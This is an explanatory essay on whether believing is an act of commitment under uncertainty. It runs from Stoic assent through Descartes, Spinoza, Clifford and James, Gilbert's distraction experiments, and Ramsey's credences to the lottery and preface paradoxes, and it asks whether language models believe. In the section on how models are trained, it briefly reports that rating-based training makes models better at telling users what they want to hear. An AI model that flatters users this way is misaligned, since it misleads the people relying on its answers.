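# Belief as commitment under uncertainty, and whether language models can believe

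## What it would mean for believing to be an act

In philosophy, belief is the attitude a person has toward whatever she takes to be true. Most theories treat it as a state, either a representation in the mind that guides thought and behaviour or a standing readiness to speak, act and react in certain ways. Some philosophers have held instead that believing is something a thinker does. On one such view, to believe something is to commit to its truth while aware that one may not know it.

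This old dispute now matters to researchers who ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, believe anything. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. A program might qualify fairly easily if belief only requires being in the right state, but it might not if belief requires doing something in the face of doubt.

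Suppose a friend asks Ruth when a certain bridge opened. Ruth read about it years ago and half remembers the date, so she answers, "1932, I believe."

According to the view, three things are true of Ruth. She recognises that she may not know when the bridge opened, she still takes it as true that it opened in 1932, and in doing so she becomes answerable for that date. Being answerable means that she has made a mistake if the bridge opened in 1930, and that her friend can reasonably ask where she got the date. Without the recognition, Ruth would simply be sure of herself. If she didn't take 1932 as the date, she would only have a doubt. Answerability distinguishes her from someone in a guessing game, who loses a point for naming the wrong year but isn't expected to defend the answer.

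Different philosophers defend these parts, and few hold all of them. Marcus, in *‘Belief’ and Belief*, allows for "weak belief", in which a person relies on something while taking herself not to know it, but treats this as only one of the states called belief, and not the basic one. The idea that taking something as true is a distinct step goes back to the Stoics, and Descartes had a version of it. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, defines believing as committing to a proposition's truth and does not include uncertainty in the definition.

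The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi came closest to a complete version of this view, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Grene, in *The Personal And The Subjective*, quotes Polanyi's description of intellectual commitment as "a responsible decision", and adds that a commitment is "a personal act that carries risk, fallibility, in its very nature". Grene, who had worked with Polanyi on the book, also admitted to worrying that he found commitments everywhere, from perception to worship, which makes it unclear what the word is for. The worry is fair, because if seeing a cup on the table is already a commitment, then calling Ruth's answer a commitment doesn't set it apart.

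### The standard use of "belief"

The thesis departs from standard philosophical usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers normally use "belief" for whatever a person takes to be the case, without implying uncertainty or extended reflection. Its examples are mundane, such as people's beliefs that they have heads, that it is a particular century, and that there is a mug on the desk in front of them. In everyday English, "believe" does suggest uncertainty, as in "I believe it will rain tomorrow", an example from Suzgun and colleagues' *Belief in the Machine* (2024).

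Ruth uses "I believe" in its everyday sense, as a hedge. A philosopher using the standard sense would say that she believes the bridge opened in 1932, but would say just as readily that she believes she has a head, which she would never hedge about. So a sceptic can object that the thesis turns a habit of speech into a theory of belief.

Another difficulty is that acts happen at a particular time, and most beliefs don't seem to. People go on believing things in their sleep, which is why philosophers distinguish occurrent belief, which is present to mind, from dispositional belief, which persists when it isn't. A defender can reply that an act may have lasting effects, as when a promise made on Monday still binds on Thursday while the promiser is asleep. But someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on,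 and nobody has performed an act for each of those beliefs. The thesis is much more plausible for beliefs that a person reaches by considering a question than for belief in general.

The standard view is closer on answerability. Many philosophers accept that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. *Are language models rational?* (2024) contrasts belief with imagining, which also represents the world as being some way but does not have truth as its standard of correctness. But something can be incorrect without being answerable, because answerability requires someone who can sensibly be asked "why do you say that?" A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a freezing room is incorrect, but it cannot sensibly be asked for its reasons.

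### The terms, applied to Ruth

Ruth believes the proposition that the bridge opened in 1932. A proposition can be true or false, and different sentences, in different languages, can express the same one. Ruth's friend can doubt the same proposition that Ruth believes.

A proposition's epistemic status is whether a particular thinker knows it, has good support for it, is guessing it or has no support for it. An archivist who has the opening-day programme knows the date, while Ruth has something between good support and a guess. The date is the same for both of them, and Ruth can misjudge how good her grounds are.

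The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged it in 1963 with cases in which a justified belief is true by luck. Suppose Ruth copied a bridge's opening date, 1932, from a plaque that belonged to the neighbouring bridge, which happened to open in the same year. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know the date. Most later accounts revise the analysis but still treat belief as part of knowledge.

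This leads the thesis to an absurd conclusion. If knowing includes believing, and believing includes recognising that one may not know, then the archivist, who has no doubts at all, doesn't believe the date and so can't know it. A defender could deny that knowledge involves belief, as a few philosophers do on other grounds, or could weaken the recognition to a general awareness that people get dates wrong, which the archivist surely has. The easier reply is, again, that the thesis describes only some beliefs.

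Credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. The standard way to measure it is through betting. Suppose Ruth is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge opened in 1932 and nothing otherwise. If her credence that it did is p, the ticket is worth p dollars to her on average, so that is the most she should pay. If she will pay up to 70 cents, her credence is 0.7. Belief does not correspond exactly to credence. Many people find it natural to say that someone can have a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket in a huge, fair lottery will lose without believing that it will, yet believe, with a much lower credence, that her son is at school.

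Assent is the supposed act of taking as true a proposition that one has so far only considered. For example, 1930 and 1932 might both come to Ruth's mind, and she might spend a moment believing neither before she settles on 1932. Philosophers and psychologists dispute whether the settling is a separate step.

Acceptance is taking a proposition for granted for some purpose, whether or not one believes it, and people have more voluntary control over it than over belief. If Ruth is writing a pub quiz and has to print the sheets tonight, she can decide to use 1932. Belief can also occur without acceptance. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a person may believe a ladder is stable but not take that for granted until she has checked it. Similarly, Ruth might believe the date but refuse to order a bronze plaque until she has looked it up. Her refusal is hesitation, which means holding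 back from assent or action because one's grounds may be insufficient.

An opponent can also use acceptance to redescribe the original case. They can agree that Ruth does something when she answers, but say that she is accepting 1932 for the purposes of the conversation, and that whatever belief she has was there before her friend asked.

### How a language model answers the same question

A language model can also be asked the friend's question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how such a model produces text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "open" comes to reflect which bridge the question is about.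 A small neural network then reworks each list separately. From the final list, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, "1932" might get 0.7, while "1930" and other tokens share the rest. (A year may take two tokens, in which case their probabilities multiply. If "19" gets 0.98 and "32" then gets about 0.71, the result is still about 0.7.) A sampling procedure picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text. The computation then runs again for the next token.

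The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, developers feed the network the beginning of a passage and adjust its parameters, the numbers that define it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. After enough pages about bridges, "1932" becomes the likely continuation. In the second phase, people rate whole answers, often with help from a model trained to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein say this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. So a model may produce "1932, I believe" rather than just "1932" only because raters liked a modest tone.

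Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is generated like any other text, and every later token depends on it, so it can change the answer. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with reasoning off and on, and asked them whether it makes sense for a speaker to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". With reasoning on, every family of models accepted such sentences less often, though by very different amounts.

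Researchers can also inspect the network's internal activity, and more precisely than anyone can inspect Ruth's brain. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal numbers alone, without the text of the prompt, to distinguish true statements from false ones, for example. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found that the internal activity of large models is strongly sensitive to truth, and that pushing the activity along the directions their probes identified reliably changed the models' behaviour.

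### Where commitment or hesitation could be

The 0.7 is a probability for a piece of text, though it may also reflect a credence. Some of the remaining 0.3 may belong to "It", the first word of "It opened in 1932", which gives the same answer. If the prompt asks for the answer of a schoolboy who gets every date wrong, the probability of "1932" may drop to almost zero, though the network holds the same information about the bridge. Even a credence of 0.7 would not be a commitment. If the bridge opened in 1930, someone whose only attitude was a credence of 0.7 that it opened in 1932 was less accurate than she could have been, but she never took a position that turned out false.

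Sampling settles on one answer out of many possible ones, but it does so by a random draw. In about three of every ten fresh conversations, the answer would begin some other way, though the model had learned and reconsidered nothing. Operators can also change the odds through a setting called temperature. If there are just two candidates, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of one half squares both numbers and rescales them, which raises the first to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. It would be odd to say that the model had become more committed to the date because an operator lowered the temperature.

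Once "1932" is in the text, though, it influences everything that follows, and the model usually continues as if the bridge opened that year. In a sense the model sticks to its answer for as long as the instance lasts, meaning the one running conversation. A new conversation starts from the same trained weights with no trace of that answer, unless the developers have added some form of memory.

A user sees none of this, only an unqualified "1932". *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early attempt to detect and update beliefs in models, followed linguistics in describing such statements as displaying "full commitment" to a proposition's truth. The paper acknowledged that this leaves out changes in confidence. It counted a belief as updated only when the output changed, so a drop in the probability of "1932" from 0.7 to 0.51 would not count.

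Saying the words does not by itself commit anyone either. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a pupil called Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Her remark isn't absurd, because she was only reading the sentence, not vouching for it. The same remark would have made no sense if she had been asserting that the gate was closed. A model that outputs "1932" might be more like Ruth or more like Robin, and the output is the same either way.

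Written reasoning is the closest outward match to the thesis. A model may generate 1932 as a candidate, compare it with 1930, write that the evidence is thin, perhaps run a web search, and then settle on an answer. Written reasoning also changes what the 0.7 means. If seven in ten runs of reasoning arrive at 1932 and three at 1930, and the model then gives each run's conclusion a probability close to 1, the overall probability of answering "1932" is an average over the possible runs, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, but hardly any doubt remains within a single run at the moment of answering. This could be hesitation followed by a decision, or a random choice made a few sentences earlier. Hesitation means holding back because one's grounds may be insufficient. There is some basis for calling it hesitation if phrases like "I'm not certain" appear mainly where the model's information is poor, and go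 along with checking or declining to answer. If the phrases are just as common when the question is about the capital of France, they are probably a mannerism left over from training.

A probe might class "the bridge opened in 1932" as true from a network's internal activity before the model has produced any of its answer. Someone who thinks belief is a state can call that activity the belief, provided it also guides what the model does. Someone who thinks belief is an act will reply that the activity is only what a thinker has before assent, the half memory rather than the taking of it as true. The probe would give the same reading on both accounts, so it can't decide between them. It would help to know whether people, at least, take any further step once they have the half memory.

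## Whether assent is a separate act: from the Stoics to laboratory tests

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought that belief requires a further step after an impression. A person can't help having an impression, such as the impression that a bridge opened in 1932. Her mind then assents to it or withholds assent, and she believes that the bridge opened in 1932 only if she assents. Cicero reports that Zeno illustrated this with his hand. An open palm stood for an impression, slightly curled fingers for assent, and a closed fist for a secure grasp of the truth. Zeno then gripped the fist with his other hand to represent knowledge, which he thought only a wise person had.

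The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a Stoic philosopher who turned pale in a storm at sea. When a fellow passenger asked why a Stoic should be afraid, the philosopher answered, following Epictetus, that a terrifying impression can make anyone turn pale before the mind can act. The wise person turns pale like everyone else but doesn't assent to the impression that something dreadful is happening.

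Assent in this sense needn't involve deliberation. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, compared the mind to a cylinder that someone pushes. The push starts it moving, but it rolls because it is round. In the same way, an impression prompts a person to assent, but whether she does depends on what her mind is like. Chrysippus thought this was enough to make the assent her own doing, even if she never weighed the alternatives.

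The Stoics would still have told Ruth to say nothing. They held that people should assent only to impressions so clear that they couldn't be false, and that assenting to anything less was a fault, even when the belief turned out true. Sceptics in Plato's Academy replied that no impression is that clear, so a consistent Stoic would never assent to anything. The Stoics objected that nobody could act without assenting. The sceptic Carneades answered that a person can follow a persuasive impression without assenting to it, much as Ruth can print 1932 in her quiz without believing it. Both schools regarded assent without certainty as a mistake.

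In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas took from Augustine a definition of believing as thinking with assent, where "thinking" means inquiring into something without yet seeing that it is true. Someone who knows a theorem from its proof assents firmly and has nothing left to inquire into. Someone with an opinion leans to one side but fears that the other may be right. A believer holds to one side as firmly as the person who knows, although she hasn't seen the truth for herself. Aquinas says that her will moves her intellect to assent, because what she has seen doesn't compel her to.

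This is an early pairing of firm commitment with unfinished inquiry, but it doesn't fit Ruth. She fears that the year may have been 1930, so in Aquinas's terms she has only an opinion. Aquinas was mainly thinking of religious faith. His believer knows that she doesn't see the truth of what she believes, but she doesn't suspect that it is false. His account lacks Polanyi's idea that commitment carries a risk of error.

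### Descartes, Spinoza and Hume

Descartes used assent to explain error. In the Fourth Meditation (1641) he asks how he can ever be mistaken if a God who doesn't deceive made his mind. He answers that the intellect only presents ideas, and that error arises only when the will affirms or denies them. The will can affirm ideas that the intellect doesn't perceive clearly, and people go wrong when it does. His remedy is to withhold assent from such ideas.

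Descartes adds that someone who affirms an unclear idea is at fault even if it happens to be true, because she was right only by luck. On this view Ruth is responsible for how she formed her judgment, as well as for whether she got the date right. Descartes also admits that he can't help affirming what he perceives with complete clarity. The power to withhold assent therefore matters when perception is less than clear, as Ruth's is.

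Spinoza denied that there is any such power. In the *Ethics* (1677) he argues that every idea already includes an affirmation. Nobody can affirm that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles without having the idea of a triangle, and nobody, he says, can have the idea without affirming this. He concludes that the affirmation belongs to the idea and the will adds nothing. The example favours his argument because the sum of the angles follows from what a triangle is, while nothing in the idea of a bridge settles when it opened. Lin, in *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza*, also finds difficulties in the argument. Some recent interpreters have tried to defend Spinoza by reducing affirmation to striving for self-preservation, but Lin rejects this because it breaks the connection between affirmation and truth, which Spinoza wanted to keep.

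Spinoza's account of doubt is more persuasive. A child who imagines a winged horse, and has no other idea that rules it out, will take the horse to be there. Adults won't, because they have plenty of ideas that rule it out. For Spinoza, suspending judgement is itself a perception, the awareness that one doesn't perceive the matter adequately. When Ruth wavers between 1930 and 1932, each idea keeps her from believing the other. She settles on 1932 when that idea outweighs the other, without any further act on her part.

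Hume agreed that belief isn't chosen. Hacker reconstructs his reasoning in *Of the Ontology of Belief*. One person can believe exactly what another merely entertains, so the difference can't lie in what they have in mind. It can't be something the believer adds voluntarily either, because then she could believe whatever she liked. (Bernard Williams later argued that believing at will is impossible in principle.) Hume concluded that an idea feels livelier, firmer and steadier when a person believes it, and that this feeling is "something that depends not on the will". He still called belief an "act of the mind", so calling it an act doesn't settle whether it is chosen.

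Hacker objects that a person can believe something for years without thinking about it, whereas a feeling that accompanies a thought ends when the thought does. He also points out that sensations have causes but not reasons. If Ruth's belief were a sensation, asking where she got the date would be like asking her to justify a headache. Hacker's own account of "I believe" fits Ruth better because it doesn't require her to look inward for a feeling. On his account, children first learn to assert things, then to add "I believe" when their grounds don't rule out reasonable doubt.

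### What Clifford forbade and James allowed

If assent is an act, there can be rules about when to perform it. The mathematician W. K. Clifford's rule, in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), is that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He imagines a shipowner who suspects that his old ship isn't seaworthy. Repairs would be expensive, so the owner talks himself out of his doubts, and he sincerely believes the ship is safe when he sends it off full of emigrants. It sinks. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

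Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities, partly because acting is how they get better evidence. His rule doesn't depend on Descartes's theory of the will, because people can control their inquiries even if, as Hume thought, they can't control the resulting beliefs. By the time the ship sails, the owner may be unable to doubt that it is safe, but he could have had it inspected.

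William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896). Despite the title, James didn't think that people can believe whatever they like. Nobody, he says, can decide to believe that the two dollar bills in his pocket add up to a hundred dollars. His permission covers only a choice between hypotheses that meets four conditions:

- The choice is live, meaning that each hypothesis strikes the person as something that could be true.
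- It is forced, so that declining to choose has the same practical result as choosing one side.
- It is momentous: the opportunity is unique, a lot depends on it, or the decision is irreversible.
- Evidence and argument can't settle it.

James says that when all four hold, a person's "passional nature" not only may but must decide the question. The phrase covers hopes, fears and loyalties as well as deliberate decisions. His reason is that leaving the question open is also a decision of the passions and carries the same risk of missing the truth. Clifford's rule expresses a fear of being fooled, and James sees no reason why that fear should always outweigh the hope of being right.

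This doesn't help Ruth. She can say that she doesn't know, little depends on the answer, and an archive could settle it. James would advise her to wait for evidence, as he does for most scientific questions. He has in mind religious faith and personal trust. Someone who shows no warmth until she has proof that a new acquaintance likes her may prevent a friendship that trusting him might have brought about.

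Clifford could answer that she only has to act warmly, which his rule allows, and needn't believe anything yet. James rejects this reply in a footnote, where he says that action is the measure of belief, so forbidding someone to believe a religion amounts to forbidding her to act as a believer would. But acting as if something were true doesn't seem to require believing it. A person can act on a hope, and Ruth's quiz shows that someone can also use a date without believing it. If believing does differ from acting, James needs to explain what the belief adds. The friendship example doesn't explain this, because the warm behavior is what produces the friendship.

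### Interrupting people as they read

Descartes and Spinoza disagreed partly about a matter of fact, whether people can understand a statement before they believe it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, and explained the two views by comparing the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a blue tag on each book of fact and a red tag on each novel, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has checked. A Spinozan librarian tags only the novels, so an unchecked book looks like a book of fact. Given enough time, both classify every book correctly. But if someone interrupts them before they can tag a new novel, the Cartesian won't know what it is and the Spinozan will take it for fact. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people as they learn whether a statement is true should make them remember false statements as true, but not true statements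 as false.

In the first experiment, 35 students read 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", that supposedly translated Hopi words. The words were nonsense, so the students could not check the sentences against what they already knew. Each sentence stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause, the label "true" or "false" appeared, or no label did. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the label, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they classified the labelled sentences, along with some new ones, as true, false, seen without information about their truth, or never seen.

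| Label shown | Remembered correctly, no interruption | Remembered correctly, interrupted | Remembered as the opposite, no interruption | Remembered as the opposite, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 55% | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| False | 55% | 35% | 21% | 33% |

The Spinozan model predicts this pattern, but there isn't much data behind it. After two exclusions, 33 students each judged two interrupted false sentences, giving 66 answers, so the fall from 55% to 35% amounts to about 13 answers. The rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). The students also called only 33% of interrupted false sentences "true", compared with 58% of sentences labelled true. If the model is right, the tone must have prevented the tagging only some of the time.

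Gilbert and his co-workers then tested whether a warning would help. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real or faked. Interruption lowered their accuracy on the fake smiles from 65% to 35% and left it about the same on the real ones (60% and 65%). Knowing in advance that a smile was fake made no detectable difference. Gilbert and his co-workers took this to suggest that people can't choose to start from disbelief, but each woman judged only one interrupted fake smile that she had been warned about, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

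A third experiment used no interruption. Thirty students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged whether statements about it were true. They had speed-read some of these statements roughly ten seconds before judging them. They correctly rejected 83.1% of the false statements they hadn't speed-read, but 75.5% of those they had. For true statements, speed-reading raised their accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. So reading a statement made them a little more likely to call it true, even though they had just learned the facts.

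Remembering a label is very different from believing something. The follow-up, *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), came closer to measuring belief by having participants make decisions. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe it, participants played the judge and read robbery reports that mixed true and false statements, with the colour of the print showing which were false. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one version and milder in another. Participants who could concentrate recommended about 7.0 years in prison in the first case and 6.0 in the second. Those who had to watch for a particular digit while they read recommended about 11.2 and 5.8 years, so distraction widened the gap from about one year to more than five.

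This is the most impressive result of the series, since the participants used the false information to make a decision. But a distracted reader may fail to register the colour of a sentence, and without that cue it is reasonable to assume that a statement in a crime report is true. She would then believe the statement because it appeared in a crime report, which would also explain the result and is compatible with Descartes's view.

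### What later experiments changed

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that a reader learns almost nothing from being told that "A tica is a fox" is false, since a tica could be anything else. But a reader who is told that a man doesn't own a television learns something about him. They showed 20 students faces paired with statements of both sorts and interrupted some trials with a tone. As Gilbert had found, interruption made people worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only when the statement was uninformative if false.

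They also tested directly what happens before people know whether a statement is true. Sixteen students read, for example, that a man thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to decide quickly whether "optimist" was an English word. They took 626 milliseconds if they had learned that the statement was true, 721 if they had learned that it was false, and 698 if they didn't know yet. If readers automatically accepted whatever they understood, they should have been as fast when they didn't know yet as when they had learned that the statement was true. A defender of Gilbert can point out that each statement stayed on the screen for four seconds, and Gilbert and colleagues claimed only that acceptance lasts an instant. But the shorter the acceptance is, the less it resembles what people ordinarily mean by belief.

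Background knowledge also affects how people judge a statement. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann tested Gilbert's two-stage model in four experiments. According to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, people quickly recognise a statement like "soft soap is edible" as false even when distracted. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements of varying plausibility. The bias towards "true" disappeared for implausible statements, which people seemed to treat as false from the start.

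The most damaging criticism is that guessing could explain the results of the Hopi experiment. Suppose that people remember a label 40% of the time and otherwise guess "true" or "false" equally often. They will correctly label 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of both the true and the false sentences. Now suppose that interruption halves their memory for both labels, to 20%, and makes them answer "true" in 62.5% of their guesses. They will correctly label 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 70% of the true sentences and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 50% of the false ones. Accuracy falls by 20 points for false sentences and not at all for true ones, roughly as in the experiment, even though these people store both labels as Descartes's model requires.

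Gilbert and his co-workers had considered guessing. They found that when students misjudged sentences they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. But a student who recognises a sentence and has forgotten its label may guess differently. The answer "no information" didn't suit such a student, because she had received the information and forgotten it. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found that people leaned towards "true" when they had to choose between true and false, but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, found the same when people were distracted.

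The psychologist Lena Nadarevic and a colleague used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing in two experiments that the Psychonomic Society's article describes. With trivia statements, distraction impaired memory for both the "true" and "false" labels. With the Hopi sentences, the raw scores reproduced Gilbert's pattern, but after correction for guessing, distraction had impaired only memory for "true", the opposite of what the Spinozan model predicts. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, later gave 208 people fictitious product claims that an institute had supposedly checked. If people tag only falsehoods, they shouldn't be able to tell a claim marked "true" from an unchecked one, and should remember "true" less well than "false". They remembered both labels equally well, whether most of the claims were true or most were false.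 Nobody was distracted in this study, so it tests whether people tag only falsehoods, but not whether distraction interrupts the tagging.

Some philosophers still defend the Spinozan view. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* cites 45 years of research showing that people become more inclined to believe a claim after repeated exposure, sometimes even when they know it is false. This is good evidence that belief can grow without a decision, but weaker evidence that people accept every statement as soon as they understand it, because repetition would add less to belief in a statement they had already fully accepted.

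### What is left for assent to do

If Gilbert's model were correct, the thesis that believing is an act would be almost backwards, because belief would come with understanding and rejecting a statement would take effort. A distracted reader would believe a statement just by reading it, and it would be a stretch to call that commitment. The later experiments make this model unlikely as a general account. People can apparently understand a statement while remaining undecided, so assent could be a separate act.

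That doesn't mean an act of assent occurs there. When someone instantly dismisses the idea of eating soap, what she already knows seems to be enough to make her reject it, as in Spinoza's example of the winged horse. (Steinberg writes of the "so-called" Spinozan theory, and the label is loose, because Spinoza explained disbelief by conflict between ideas rather than by tags.) Chrysippus could still call the dismissal her own doing, because it reflects what her mind is like. Descartes also required that she be able to make or withhold the judgment. An experiment in which people may answer "undecided" shows that they can be in doubt, but not how they resolve it.

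The participants also had little reason to weigh evidence. An experimenter told them what was true, and they tried to remember it. Ruth has to produce the candidates herself and judge how far to trust her memory, and she could stop at "I don't know". If people ever settle a question by a separate act of assent, they are more likely to do it in her position than when they read on a screen that a twyrin is a doctor.

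## Confidence, acceptance and taking a stand in twentieth-century philosophy

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure a person's confidence in a belief by what she would do because of it. He rejected the idea that a firmer belief is a stronger feeling, which would follow if belief were a feeling, as Hume thought. Ramsey pointed out that people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, because they take those things for granted.

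In one of his examples, a walker at a crossroads thinks, without being sure, that one of the roads is right. She sets off along it but keeps an eye out for someone to ask, and then sees a man half a mile away across the fields. Suppose that the man certainly knows the way and that taking the wrong road would waste 40 minutes. If her credence that she is on the right road is p, going on without asking will waste (1 − p) × 40 minutes on average, so she should cross the fields only if the detour takes less time than that. If the longest detour she would make is 12 minutes, then (1 − p) × 40 = 12, and p is 0.7.

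Betting measures the same thing. Ramsey thought it a rough measure, because some people dislike gambling and an extra dollar matters less to the rich. But it helps to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose Ruth would pay 70 cents for her $1 ticket on 1932, and also 40 cents for one that pays $1 if the bridge opened in any other year. Someone could sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one will pay, so she would lose 10 cents whatever the date. If her two prices add up to exactly $1, she can't be made to lose money this way.

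In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped treating credence as a psychological quantity and instead read it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. On this reading, a person has a credence of 0.7 if that is the number that makes sense of her choices. She needn't do anything to have that credence, or even know that she has it.

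The walker acts sensibly despite her doubts, and we can describe how she does so without saying whether she believes she is on the right road. Richard Jeffrey, who developed Ramsey's approach after the war, thought that outright belief would add very little to this description, and that Ramsey had already taken what was useful from the ordinary notion of belief.

One reply is that outright belief saves work. If Ruth believes that the bridge opened in 1932, she can plan its centenary for 2032 and ignore 2030. With only a credence of 0.7, she has to allow for both years at every later step. Another reply is that people can withhold belief even as their confidence rises. After hearing strong evidence, a juror may think the defendant is very probably guilty, yet refuse to believe it until the lawyers have finished. The juror seems to be withholding belief itself, which would be hard to describe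 if belief were only a high credence.

### A lottery, and a book with mistakes in it

Some philosophers identify belief with high credence. The Lockean thesis, as stated in Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, is that believing a proposition is rational exactly when it is rational to have a degree of belief in it above some threshold close to but below 1. The thesis conflicts with two principles that seem just as obvious. The first is that if it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe their conjunction. The second is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

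Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and the threshold is 0.99. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so Ruth should believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. She can join these beliefs two at a time until she believes that all 1,000 tickets will lose, even though she is certain that one will win.

The conflict appears at the tenth ticket. The probability that the first nine tickets all lose is 0.991, which is above the threshold, but the probability that the first ten all lose is 0.99, which is not. The principle about joining beliefs then requires Ruth to believe that the first ten all lose, while the Lockean thesis requires her not to. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a larger lottery brings the contradiction back. For a threshold of 0.9999, any lottery of more than 10,000 tickets is large enough. A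 threshold of 1 would leave people with hardly any beliefs.

Henry Kyburg, who introduced the puzzle in 1961, gave up the principle about joining beliefs. Others deny that Ruth should believe that ticket 1 will lose, though they let her believe a newspaper's report that her football team won, even if papers get one result in 500 wrong. Martin Smith has suggested that the difference is whether a mistake would need an explanation. A wrong report would need one, because something must have gone wrong at the paper, but a win for ticket 1 would not, because some ticket had to win.

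This partly supports the view that belief is a commitment. If a friend asks Ruth how she knows that her team won, she can name the paper, but if he asks how she knows that ticket 1 lost, she can only repeat the odds, which are the same for the winning ticket. But the comparison may show only that belief needs a certain kind of evidence, which a person can have without performing any act.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a case in which refusing to believe is much harder. Academic authors often thank their colleagues and take responsibility for the errors that remain. Some go further and admit that there are errors. Makinson quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who wrote that the errors in his book were there in spite of his colleagues' wise advice. An author like this believes every statement in the book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, having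 received corrections to earlier books. The author knows that these beliefs can't all be true, yet each of them seems reasonable.

Suppose the book makes 1,000 statements, and the author has a credence of 0.995 in each and treats them as independent. The probability that they are all true is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.007, so the author's credence that at least one is false is about 0.993. Every statement in the book meets a threshold of 0.99, and so does the preface's admission of error.

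The author's credences raise no puzzle, because 0.995 for each statement is exactly consistent with 0.007 for all of them together. The puzzle arises only when the author believes outright. The author can't escape it by declining to believe the individual statements, as Ruth did with the lottery, because the author asserts them in the book.

Makinson's tentative answer is that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them isn't. He admits the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set has to change some of the beliefs. But the author has no idea which statement in the book to drop, and dropping the preface's admission of error would mean ignoring the earlier corrections. Thinking of belief as a commitment can explain why the author's position seems so normal, though it doesn't make the beliefs consistent. A person who makes a thousand promises may sincerely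 mean each one and still expect to break one of them. That expectation doesn't release her from any of the promises. Similarly, a reader can ask the author to defend any statement in the book, despite the preface.

Moss's *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019) gives a more recent reply, which models full belief on loose talk and doesn't appeal to commitment. Someone who says at two minutes past three that it is three o'clock is speaking loosely, and for most purposes the two minutes don't matter. Similarly, a person with a credence of 0.995 may count as believing something because, for the purposes at hand, she might as well be certain. On this view, the preface paradox mixes two standards. By the loose standard, the author is certain of every statement and can ignore the small doubts. When she asks what those doubts add up to, she is no longer ignoring them, and by this stricter standard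 she isn't certain of the individual statements either.

Moss's account explains the preface paradox without requiring anyone to accept contradictory beliefs. It also leaves no role for an act of belief, since a person's credences and purpose settle whether she believes something. On this account, when Ruth says "1932, I believe", she is probably reporting something weaker than full belief, because her credence of 0.7 is far from 1 for nearly any purpose.

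### When an answer is worth the risk

Ruth does answer, however, and it is possible to work out when she should. Suppose a quiz gives her 1 point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank. If her credence in her best answer is c, the expected score for giving it is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × k.

This is more than 0, the score for a blank, only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 3/4. If Ruth's credence is 0.7, her expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so she should leave the question blank.

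| Penalty k | Credence needed to answer | Expected score at a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | above 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | above 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 99 | above 0.99 | −29 |

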